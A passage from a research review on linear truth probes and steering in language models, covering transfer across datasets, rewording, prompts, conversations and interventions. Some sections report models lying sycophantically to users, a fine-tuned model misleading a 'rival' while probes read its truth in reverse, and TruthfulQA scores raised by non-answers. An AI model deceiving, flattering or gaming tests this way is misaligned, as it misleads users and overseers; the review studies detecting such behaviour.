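The probe's AUROC on affirmative statements was almost perfect in layers 4 to 10, where the backwards ranking occurred. If the shares are proportional to squared lengths, t_P was about twice as long as t_G at layer 7, so the formula correctly predicts the inversion there. It also predicts the recovery once t_G became longer than t_P.

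Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is specific to one stage of the computation. The two directions happen to be equally important at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed. Together they account for about 0.48 of the variation related to truth at layer 7 and 0.66 at layer 12, and the rest lies in other directions.

The stage comes at different depths in different models. Halfway through the layers, t_P was still longer than t_G in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but t_G was already longer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models have stronger ones, particularly under negation. These models differ in more than capability, but the pattern fits Marks and Tegmark's results for the three sizes of Llama-2.

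A high score on affirmative data is therefore a poor guide to which layer to use. The separation measure used to choose a layer also peaked at different layers for different kinds of statement. Polarity probably caused the inversion in Poulis and colleagues' test, because the negated statements use the same cities and countries as the affirmative ones, and all statements end in a full stop. The test didn't compare the directions with the model's own answers, so it doesn't show which layer's direction matters for those answers.

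### New topics and broader training data

Pairing a dataset with its opposite removes one misleading feature. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tried to remove many such features at once by training probes on more than 40 datasets. Probes trained on a single task had failed on others, but training on many datasets improved transfer. The variety of the datasets mattered more than the number of examples.

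A simple calculation shows why variety would matter more. Suppose that the difference in means for each dataset is the truth direction t plus a quirk of that dataset, and that all the quirks have the same length s and are at right angles to one another. Averaging K datasets gives

t + (quirk₁ + … + quirk_K) / K

and the quirks' combined length is s/√K. With 40 datasets, it falls to about 16% of its original length while t stays the same. More examples from one dataset estimate t plus that dataset's quirk more precisely, but the quirk remains. Averaging also leaves in place any feature that goes with truth in all 40 datasets, such as being widely believed.

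*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested probes trained on simple declarative statements. They transferred well to logical transformations of those statements, and less well to harder question sets such as MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Poulis and colleagues suggest that task difficulty accounts for some of the gap, but the question sets also differ from the training data in subject and clarity of wording.

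A single direction can also perform poorly when the data mixes topics from the start. Vicidomini compared one direction with a logistic regression on the whole hidden state of Qwen2.5-1.5B, testing both on held-out pairs.

| Statements | One direction | Full probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, a set of factual claims | 0.792 | 0.854 |
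| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA combined | 0.638 | 0.841 |

From the second row to the third, the full probe's AUROC hardly changed, while the single direction's fell by 0.15. The mixture was therefore about as decodable as CounterFact alone, but no single direction suited all of it. Vicidomini explains this by proposing that each category of fact has a somewhat different truth direction. A linear probe that does well on a mixture may be combining several cues, so its score isn't evidence of a single truth direction.

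The pairs rule out some surface features. The two sentences in a pair share a subject and a pattern and differ in one content word, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Both also end in a full stop, where Vicidomini took the hidden state. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer word, and the AUROC was slightly above chance even in the embeddings, before the model had done any computation (0.534 on average across six models). The gap between the single direction and the full probe also shrank from 0.094 to 0.016. A truth signal that looks one-dimensional may therefore partly reflect the last word.

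### Rewording

Haller and colleagues kept the facts and changed how the sentences looked. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, moved clauses into an unusual order ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated statements into French and Spanish by machine. They also negated statements and reversed the labels to match. To measure how unfamiliar a text was to the model, they used its perplexity,

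exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens) )

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was a reasonable stand-in for familiarity, since in OLMo, whose training text is public, it closely followed how often the word sequences occurred in that text.

Unlike the other researchers in this section, Haller and colleagues both trained and tested new probes on the altered statements. A drop in score therefore means that the hidden states of true and false statements had become harder to tell apart, not that the probe depended on the old wording.

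The scores dropped in every model family and on all four datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the standardised slope of AUROC against perplexity was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the nonlinear probe and −0.64 for asking the model whether the statement was true. The nonlinear probe's slope was about four times steeper on MMLU than on Azaria and Mitchell's statements. Scores also dropped on MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in their ordinary form, so missing knowledge can't explain all of the decline. They fell less on some subjects, such as marketing and sociology, than on others, such as history, and the amount of training text on a subject didn't explain the difference.

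The decline was steeper in larger Llama models, so larger models may have done worse. This is consistent with Marks and Tegmark's finding that transfer improves with size, because they tested probes across topics and kept the wording clean.

The cause of the drop is less clear. Many typing errors or a poor translation can change a sentence's meaning or make it unclear, and the hidden states for true and false sentences should then be harder to separate. Perplexity is also the only scale for comparing the alterations, so a French sentence and a misspelt English one count as equivalent if their perplexities match. The result is a reason to trust truth probes less on unusual text, but it doesn't establish that models store facts only in particular wordings.

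Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, tested a fixed direction on paraphrases. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe distinguished the two copies' hidden states with an AUROC above 0.999 in every model.

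The probe also transferred from TruthfulQA to MMLU, with its AUROC changing by less than 0.007 in four of the models and falling by 0.087 in Pythia-1.4B, the smallest. But the probe's AUROC dropped to near chance on paraphrases of the original questions, so a probe that works on a new topic may still fail when questions are reworded.

Two other controls, matching the answers for length and keeping all versions of a question on the same side of the training split, made little difference in most models. The extra training was a larger complication. Zolfaghari used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, and found that LoRA training alone changed the hidden states enough for a probe to detect it with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, whatever the training data contained. That change was largely, but not entirely, separate from the difference between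 the correct and incorrect copies. Since the probe compared two versions of a model instead of true and false statements within one, its failure on paraphrases may not apply to the truth directions in ordinary models.

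## Truth directions tested on harder tasks, conversations and lies

A model can recall a city's country in one step, with no other text in the prompt to interfere. A harder test of truth directions fitted to statements of such facts is whether they still work when the model has to derive the answer, when other text surrounds the statement, or when the model itself is saying something false.

### Arithmetic and counting

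Poulis and colleagues wrote nine sets of true and false statements that need progressively more steps to check. They trained a linear probe on each set at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on the other sets without retraining.

| Kind | What the statement requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | One fact, one negated fact, or two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France |
| Counting | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
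| Counting | Counting over five cities, or two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| Arithmetic | One, two or three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |

The false arithmetic statements were off by between 1 and 10, so a probe couldn't spot them from the rough size of the answer.

Probes for the three fact sets were almost perfect from the early or middle layers onward. Probes for arithmetic and for counting over five or six cities became accurate only in much later layers. Probes for counting over two cities performed like those for the fact sets, probably because the model can check both cities without counting. Scores fell when the list grew to three cities, and barely fell further at four or five. The difficulty therefore seems to be keeping a count rather than the length of the list.

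Transfer weakened as the number of steps grew. These are AUROCs at layer 25.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | The three fact sets | 0.96 |
| Two operations | Three operations | below 0.65 |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting over five cities | Counting over five cities | 0.82 |

The first row is the best evidence here for a shared direction, since sums and statements about cities share neither topic nor wording. The last two rows show that Llama's hidden states carry some information about the harder counts, but not along the direction that works for the easy ones.

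Poulis and colleagues attribute the weak results to the difficulty of the tasks. They acknowledge that harder statements are also longer, and they didn't check whether Llama could tell which statements were true. If the model can't compute a three-operation sum by the time it reaches the full stop, its hidden state won't encode whether the statement is true, and a probe can't detect it. The arithmetic probes also had only 700 training examples for 4,096 weights, so some of the weakness may be due to overfitting. However, the drop on harder counting tasks also occurred in a smaller Llama model and two Gemma-2 models.

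### An instruction to judge correctness

Most studies of truth directions give the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For the three fact sets, the directions found by probes trained on the two kinds of prompt were almost at right angles. Probes trained on bare statements also lost accuracy on the prompts with the question, sharply at some layers. However, four differently worded instructions gave similar directions.

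The instruction improved how well some probes transferred. Probes trained on one-operation sums went from 0.96 to 1.0 on the fact sets, and probes trained on two-operation sums, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, the instruction instead improved transfer from counting to facts.

In control prompts, replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Dropping "Answer" but keeping the question returned the direction to nearly the one for bare statements, so the question alone doesn't produce the effect. The direction probably changes because the model is about to write its verdict after "Answer:", and the hidden state there holds the coming answer as well as whatever the model computed about the statement. Marks and Tegmark saw the same thing at the end of their prompts in Llama-2. A prefix of unrelated words ("Green table running bright") also turned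 the direction, though by less, and it didn't improve transfer.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures don't justify some researchers' conclusion that each domain has its own truth direction, because a probe trained on one domain may miss a general direction that exists. They propose that the same hidden states contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work in all domains to some that work in only one.

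Their main tests used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides");
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level");
- logical, such as inferences from "if" statements;
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor");
- ethical, which covers whether an action is generally thought wrong.

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and stated a different answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. For what they call expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so true statements count as lies and false ones as honest.

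Each probe scored above 0.95 on held-out examples of its own kind. Probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another but scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. On the expectation-inverted set, a probe that followed literal truth perfectly would score 0 and one that followed what the user expects would score 1, so these probes did neither consistently. A probe trained on that set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which suggests that it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

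#### How general and narrow directions can coexist

A probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each set as the best probe trained on that set alone. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists despite the poor transfer between pairs. The earlier polarity results were similar, since one direction separates true from false statements with or without "not", even though probes trained on affirmative statements miss it.

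But a direction can work on every task without measuring a single shared property. Suppose true and false facts lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while honest and sycophantic answers lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 0) separates only the facts, and (0, 1) separates only the answers. Their sum, (1, 1), separates both pairs even though the two properties are unrelated. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility because steering along narrow directions slightly improved Llama's factual answers, while steering along the general direction made them slightly worse.

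To separate general truth directions from domain-specific ones, the researchers trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what remained, and repeated this. The first direction classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain. After removing several such directions, they applied the same procedure to one domain at a time. The new directions were accurate in their own domain but near chance in most others. Removing everything that linearly predicts truth in one domain also worsened transfer between some pairs of the remaining domains but not others, so some directions work in several domains but not all.

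#### Which similarity predicts transfer

The ordinary cosine between two probes predicted transfer poorly, with an R squared of 0.56. Ying and colleagues did much better with a version that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The R squared rose to 0.98. As an example, take the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look almost opposed. If the data have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the weighted cosine is 91/109, or 0.83, and the two probes rank most examples alike.

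The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. Since the probe trained on the test domain ranks that domain almost perfectly, any probe that correlates with it will do well there too. Computing the weighted cosine requires a good probe for the new domain, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Still, it shows that the near right angles Poulis and colleagues found between prompts don't by themselves mean that two probes would disagree.

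#### What post-training changes

Companies turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat assistant through further training, called post-training. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but the ethical) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B's family and Llama-3.1-8B. In the chat versions they scored 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training moves sycophancy away from other falsehoods, which may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is correlational, and in the Qwen models the difference appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

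### Whether the model's own answer is right

Azaria and Mitchell's probes, like most truth probes since, mainly judge statements that the model did not write. Judging whether an answer the model has just written is correct is a different task, because the wrong answers are ones the model was likely to give, and the label depends on the model's abilities as well as on the facts.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four Mistral and Llama 3 models answer questions freely, then trained linear probes to predict which answers were right. The choice of token mattered a great deal. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the token to probe is the last one in "Hartford", not the last one in the sentence. The table shows AUROCs for two of the models on trivia questions, sentences that test gender stereotypes (Winobias), and mathematics.

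| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct: trivia, Winobias, maths | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: trivia, Winobias, maths |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score within the answer | 0.75, 0.53, 0.71 | 0.79, 0.61, 0.89 |
| Asking the model if its answer is right | 0.74, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.73, 0.63, 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76, 0.82, 0.72 | 0.77, 0.80, 0.72 |
| Probe at the last generated token | 0.71, 0.82, 0.74 | 0.81, 0.86, 0.82 |
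| Probe at the end of the exact answer | 0.85, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.83, 0.93, 0.95 |

The probe at the end of the question already scores 0.72 to 0.82, before the model has written any of its answer, so it must be picking up how likely the model is to get such a question right. Part of the signal at the answer may also reflect this likelihood.

Orgad and colleagues held the question fixed by sampling 30 answers to each question and using the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions on which the model showed no preference for the right answer. For those questions, the probe must have used information about the individual answers.

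Orgad and colleagues tested how well truth probes transfer across ten datasets. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the researchers counted a reversed ranking as a success, so a score of 0.3 became 0.7. Even with this scoring, the probes rarely beat the lowest output score, a baseline that needs no training. They did so mainly between datasets that call for similar skills, such as factual recall or common sense. The researchers conclude that models have several notions of truth, each tied to a skill.

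#### How quickly the probes fail

Other groups reported that such probes do generalize. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trace the disagreement to the choice of test data. They trained over 2,000 probes and tested them at five distances from the training data. To score a probe, they rank answers by confidence, discard the least confident ones step by step, and track the quality of the rest. A score of 1 matches a perfect ranking, 0 is chance, and negative scores are worse than chance.

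The table follows Azaria and Mitchell's type of classifier on middle-layer hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline is simply the probability of the answer.

| Training data | Probe, short answers | Baseline, short answers | Probe, long answers | Baseline, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
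| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, only one of the eleven probing methods beat the baseline outside its training data. That method itself uses the baseline, and it did better in only one setting, with a score of 0.59. On long answers, the probing methods and the baseline were all close to chance.

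Design choices that make little difference on the dataset a probe was trained on can matter a lot on other datasets. On its own dataset, a final-layer probe scored 0.54 and a middle-layer probe scored 0.63. After training on one other dataset for the same task, they scored −0.12 and 0.26. The losses were smaller when another language model judged the answers in place of an automatic consistency score, so some of the apparent failure comes from how researchers mark answers. New linear probes trained on each dataset still worked, which means the information is still in the hidden states but along different directions.

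#### Correct, or believed correct

Even a probe that transfers may be detecting whether the model judges its answer correct, not whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models of up to 14 billion parameters whether their own answers were correct, then examined the cases they confidently misjudged. A probe that tracks correctness should rank right answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed, while a probe that tracks self-judgement should rank them the other way round.

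An answer's correctness and the model's own judgement of it usually agree, so the difference in means between right answers the model endorses and wrong answers it rejects combines a correctness direction c and a self-judgement direction s. When the two conflict, endorsed wrong answers score higher along this combined direction than rejected right ones by an amount proportional to ‖s‖² − ‖c‖². The same arithmetic makes probes fail on negation. In the tests, the ranking usually followed self-judgement after the early layers. The hidden states came from the end of the answer, before Lu asked for any judgement, so the question can't have produced the signal.

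Lu then averaged over the four combinations to estimate c and s separately, and tested whether each transferred between mathematics and film questions. The self-judgement direction (s) transferred above chance both ways in all four models. The correctness direction (c) scored below chance every time, which means that it also ranked answers by self-judgement, since the two signals conflict in these cases. Lu kept only confident judgements on questions that a model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes not. The result therefore shows which signal the directions follow when the two conflict, but not how often they conflict.

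### Added premises

*Truth-value judgment in language models* measures how far probes judge a statement in light of the text before it, as a sensible reader should. One of its datasets includes the question of when New York has its shortest days, followed by premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" and then a proposed answer. The researchers affirmed the premises, negated them, removed them, swapped in unrelated ones or replaced their letters with random characters.

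The table gives the average probability of truth that difference-in-means probes assigned in Llama-2-7B.

| Premise | Answer it supports, probe trained without premises | Answer it contradicts, same probe | Answer it supports, probe trained with premises | Answer it contradicts, same probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Negated | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

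The real premise shifted both probes' outputs in the right direction, even for the probe trained without premises. But irrelevant text shifted them too. For the probe trained without premises, random characters shifted the output 0.68 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise 0.79 times as much. Training with premises cut these ratios to 0.51 and 0.61. The ratios count shifts in either direction, so an unrelated premise doesn't necessarily make answers look truer or falser on average.

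A model could accept a premise as stated or rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. In OLMo-7B, instruction tuning made the later layers much more sensitive to whether the text affirmed or negated the premise, which suggests that the tuned model tends to accept statements as stated. In Llama-2-13B, moving the hidden states of affirmed premises backwards along the truth direction lowered the probe's probability that the answers they support are true, by up to about ten percentage points. The probe's output for a sentence therefore depends partly on where an earlier sentence lies along that direction.

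Context also changes the direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) computed the difference between a model's hidden states for true and false completions of the same prompt, once with a relevant passage and once without. In four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two difference vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and closer together in the middle layers, though they never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it.

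### Conversations that reverse the direction

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on yes-or-no questions in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted a factuality direction to general questions and measured how far factual answers lay above non-factual ones along it. When they told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the gap became negative, so false answers scored as more factual than true ones.

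The direction might have tracked whichever answer suits the situation rather than the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data and refitted the direction, and the new one still worked under that instruction. They then replayed two conversations written for other models. In one, the model comes to claim consciousness, and in the other, it praises the powers of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. General questions kept roughly the same positions along the refitted direction, but the positions of questions about the conversation's topic reversed.

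Gemma's own answers changed as well. The table gives the percentage that Lampinen and colleagues counted as correct.

| Questions | Empty prompt | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakra result is clearer than the consciousness result, because the consciousness questions have no settled answers. The direction seems to follow what the model would say in the role it is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the representation flipped back and forth as each side spoke. Stories that the prompt presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect, and asking the model to critically review its chakra answers partly undid the reversal. Gemma 3 12B showed similar but weaker changes, and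 the 4B model changed little.

The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a second direction, just before the answer, that predicts whether the correct answer is "yes". Adding it pushed Gemma towards "yes" on the chakra questions in an empty prompt, but towards "no" after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions the effect did not reverse, so steering that works as expected in one long conversation may not in another. This evidence comes from only two conversations, and the steered direction is not the one that showed the earlier reversals.

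### When the true answer and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that training labels can make a probe score below chance on a deceptive model, so such a score does not prove that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The paper uses a simple game in which the model should tell an ally a secret yes-or-no fact and tell a rival the opposite.

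| Listener | True answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | yes | yes |
| Ally | no | no |
| Rival | yes | no |
| Rival | no | yes |

In conversations with allies, the true answer and the expected answer have the same labels, so a probe fitted only to those conversations could be tracking either one. With rivals the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true answer and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to 1.

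In a version of Gemma-2-9B that misled rivals every time, a probe fitted on conversations with allies averaged 0.006 for the true answer. A probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the truth was still decodable and the first probe had ranked the answers in reverse. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also stated the secret fact, and the probe may only have detected that statement. When the model had to infer the fact by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then reached 1.000, which is evidence against copying from the prompt.

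Ordinary held-out tests don't expose the ambiguity. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted on that prompt with one fitted on another. Both scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

The remedy is to include training cases where the two answers differ, and the labels on those cases then determine what the probe finds. Jayabahu labelled conversations with rivals by the true answer, and the probe recovered it. Ying and colleagues did the reverse for the model playing a dishonest person. Their joint training set labelled its false statements as honest, and a single probe fitted those labels too. Both approaches need labelled examples of deception, which may be unavailable for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

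## Interventions on truth and sentiment directions

Interventions test whether a model uses a direction that a probe has found. Researchers have tried them on both truth and sentiment directions.

### Making Llama-2 label false statements TRUE

Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth directions derived from statements about cities or numbers also worked on statements about Spanish words. The prompt contained two labelled examples ("The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", marked FALSE, and "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", marked TRUE), followed by a new statement for Llama-2 to label. They added the direction θ to the hidden states over the last word and full stop of false statements, and subtracted it for true ones.

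They scored the model's answer by the difference P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), averaged over statements. Call this average PD⁺ for true statements and PD⁻ for false ones when nobody intervenes, and PD* for false statements after the push. The normalized indirect effect is

NIE = (PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means a full effect. Suppose the average is 0.7 on true statements and −0.6 on false ones, and the push raises the average on false statements to 0.4. The effect is then 1.0 / 1.3, or 0.77. With an effect of 0.13, the average on false statements would reach only −0.43, and the model would still mostly answer FALSE.

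Marks and Tegmark measured both effects in Llama-2-13B, using directions computed from the city statements by difference in means and logistic regression. Each cell below gives the effect of turning false into true, then of turning true into false.

| Direction fitted to | Method | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| | Difference in means | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
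| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| | Difference in means | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.61, 0.96 |
| | Difference in means | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.54, 1.02 |
| | Difference in means | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.18, 0.46 |
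| | Difference in means | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |

The methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy did not predict how strongly pushing along a direction affected the model. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13B model it cut the effect of pushing along the difference-in-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements.

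The methods differ much less in the 70B model. Every direction fitted to true and false statements made this model reject true statements almost completely, and making it accept false ones was harder with either method.

#### How far each method pushes

Part of the gap may come from the length of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by that probe's own reckoning, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. Let δ be the difference in means and w the weights of the probe. The scaled push θ must then satisfy

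w·θ = w·δ

For the difference-in-means probe, θ is δ. For logistic regression, θ points along w and has length ‖δ‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between w and δ. θ is therefore shorter for logistic regression unless w and δ point in the same direction, and at 60° it is half as long.

If the answer depends only on the position along δ and changes in proportion to it, the logistic regression push has cos² φ times the effect of the other push. The ratio of 0.13 to 0.77 is 0.17, which corresponds to an angle of about 66°. This fits Marks and Tegmark's explanation that logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from other features. But the scores depend on both the direction and the length of each push, and separating the two would require pushes of equal length.

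#### Directions from likely text

The results in the last rows of the table are harder to explain. Those directions come from the nonfactual text that Marks and Tegmark used to test for text probability, and probes fitted to it were poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Yet in the 13B model, the difference-in-means direction from this text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, far larger than those of the logistic regression direction fitted to factual statements about cities.

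Marks and Tegmark suggest that the choice of test statements may explain the effect, though they list it among the questions they could not answer. Truth and text probability are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements, so pushing towards "probable" should have similar results to pushing towards "true". Repeating the test on negated Spanish statements, where truth and probability are negatively correlated, would help distinguish the two.

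The model always answers TRUE or FALSE, so a direction could also score well by making the word "TRUE" more likely, without representing whether the statement is true. Asking the model whether the statement is false would test for this, because it would reverse the expected word.

### Inference-time intervention

Marks and Tegmark tested single-word verdicts. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to improve models' whole answers to TruthfulQA's questions by steering the models as they wrote.

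They worked on attention heads instead of the full hidden state. They trained a linear probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones and kept the small share of heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote, they changed the output x of each chosen head to

x + ασθ

Here θ is the unit-length direction from the mean of the false answers to the mean of the true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ, and α sets the strength.

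The score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA-7B, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. As in Llama-2, difference-in-means directions worked better than probe weights. Random directions had little effect. The learned directions also helped on three other question sets, but by less.

A refusal to answer counts as truthful on TruthfulQA, so a model can raise its truthfulness score by saying "I have no comment". Li and colleagues found that stronger steering produced more such answers and made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. They tuned the steering strength, α, to balance truthfulness against helpfulness. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports the same trade-off in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where answers became less informative as more heads were steered or the strength was increased. A fixed strength can also degrade answers that were already correct, so the method in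 that paper monitors the model's internal state and steers only when a score crosses a threshold. Another successor, LITO, generates answers at several strengths and selects the most accurate.

Gains on later models have been smaller, although differences in scoring prevent a direct comparison. *LinEAS* (2025) measured multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA in small Qwen and Gemma models. With 1,024 training samples, steering added at most 5 to 7 percentage points. With only 32 samples, another method, Lin-AcT, made two Qwen models less accurate than they were without steering and sharply lowered Gemma-2-2B's score on general exam questions. Free-text scores are also hard to compare across years because Li and colleagues used judges built from GPT-3, which OpenAI no longer offers, according to *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025).

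Steering towards truth also doesn't make a model stand by its answers. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) applied the truth direction of Li and colleagues to Gemma-3 in conversations where the user disputes the model's first answer. Accuracy rose before and after the challenge, but the model gave in to the user about as often as it did without steering. Steering along a separate direction fitted to sycophancy greatly reduced switches to wrong answers and barely changed accuracy.

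### Narrow truth directions steer better than general ones

Ying and colleagues compared a truth direction that classifies statements in every domain they studied with 14 directions that each work in only one. They used 1,024 factual questions with verified answers, and paired each right answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question q, they measured how much steering Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 changed

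log P(a⁺ | q) − log P(a⁻ | q)

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes are small. If the model originally gave the right answer 20 times the probability of the wrong one, a domain-specific direction would raise that ratio to about 21, and the general direction would lower it to about 18.6.

Steering had almost no effect when the model initially favoured the wrong answer. When the model was already most confident in the right answer, the domain-specific directions added about 0.10 and the general direction subtracted 0.11. Steering therefore strengthened or weakened existing preferences and rarely changed an answer. The helpful directions lowered the probability of the wrong answer and left the probability of the right one unchanged.

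Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the questions test factual knowledge, while the general direction also contains a component for sycophantic lying. The direction fitted to sycophancy alone did even more damage than the general one. The second is that the general direction may be a sum of narrow directions, and the model may use only the narrow ones. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring a model but poor for steering it. One factual test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the narrow directions were mostly fitted to facts as well.

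### Swapping and removing sentiment

Tigges and colleagues derived sentiment directions from template sentences about films and tested them with a narrower intervention than adding a vector. They paired positive and negative texts of equal length and swapped only the component along the direction, at a single layer, so the new value always came from an actual text. They counted how often this flipped Pythia-1.4B's answer between positive and negative. A second test used 460 pairs of phrases from real reviews that the model classified correctly.

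| Method | Answers flipped, templates | Answers flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

Each figure is for the method's best layer, so all of them are somewhat inflated. But swapping along a random direction changed almost nothing, so the effects come from the sentiment directions and not from the disturbance caused by swapping.

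Unlike in the truth experiments, logistic regression and difference in means performed almost equally well in this sentiment experiment. The direction trained to change the model's answer clearly worked best. Tigges and colleagues warn that such a direction can overfit its training data or move hidden states outside their normal range. This one also worked on real reviews, which were not in its training data, so it probably did not merely overfit. But when the search used two or three dimensions instead of one, it flipped fewer real reviews (49.0% and 39.4%). A larger space can contain the best single direction, so the search had probably begun to fit quirks of the templates.

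The sentiment direction accounts for much of the effect, but not all. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues identified the nine attention heads that complete the film template. Swapping what these heads read from the adjective and verb flipped 58.3% of the answers when they swapped only along the sentiment direction, and 97% when they swapped along all directions.

Removing the sentiment direction completely from Pythia-2.8B reduced its accuracy on real reviews from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. The remaining 12 points must come from information outside that direction.

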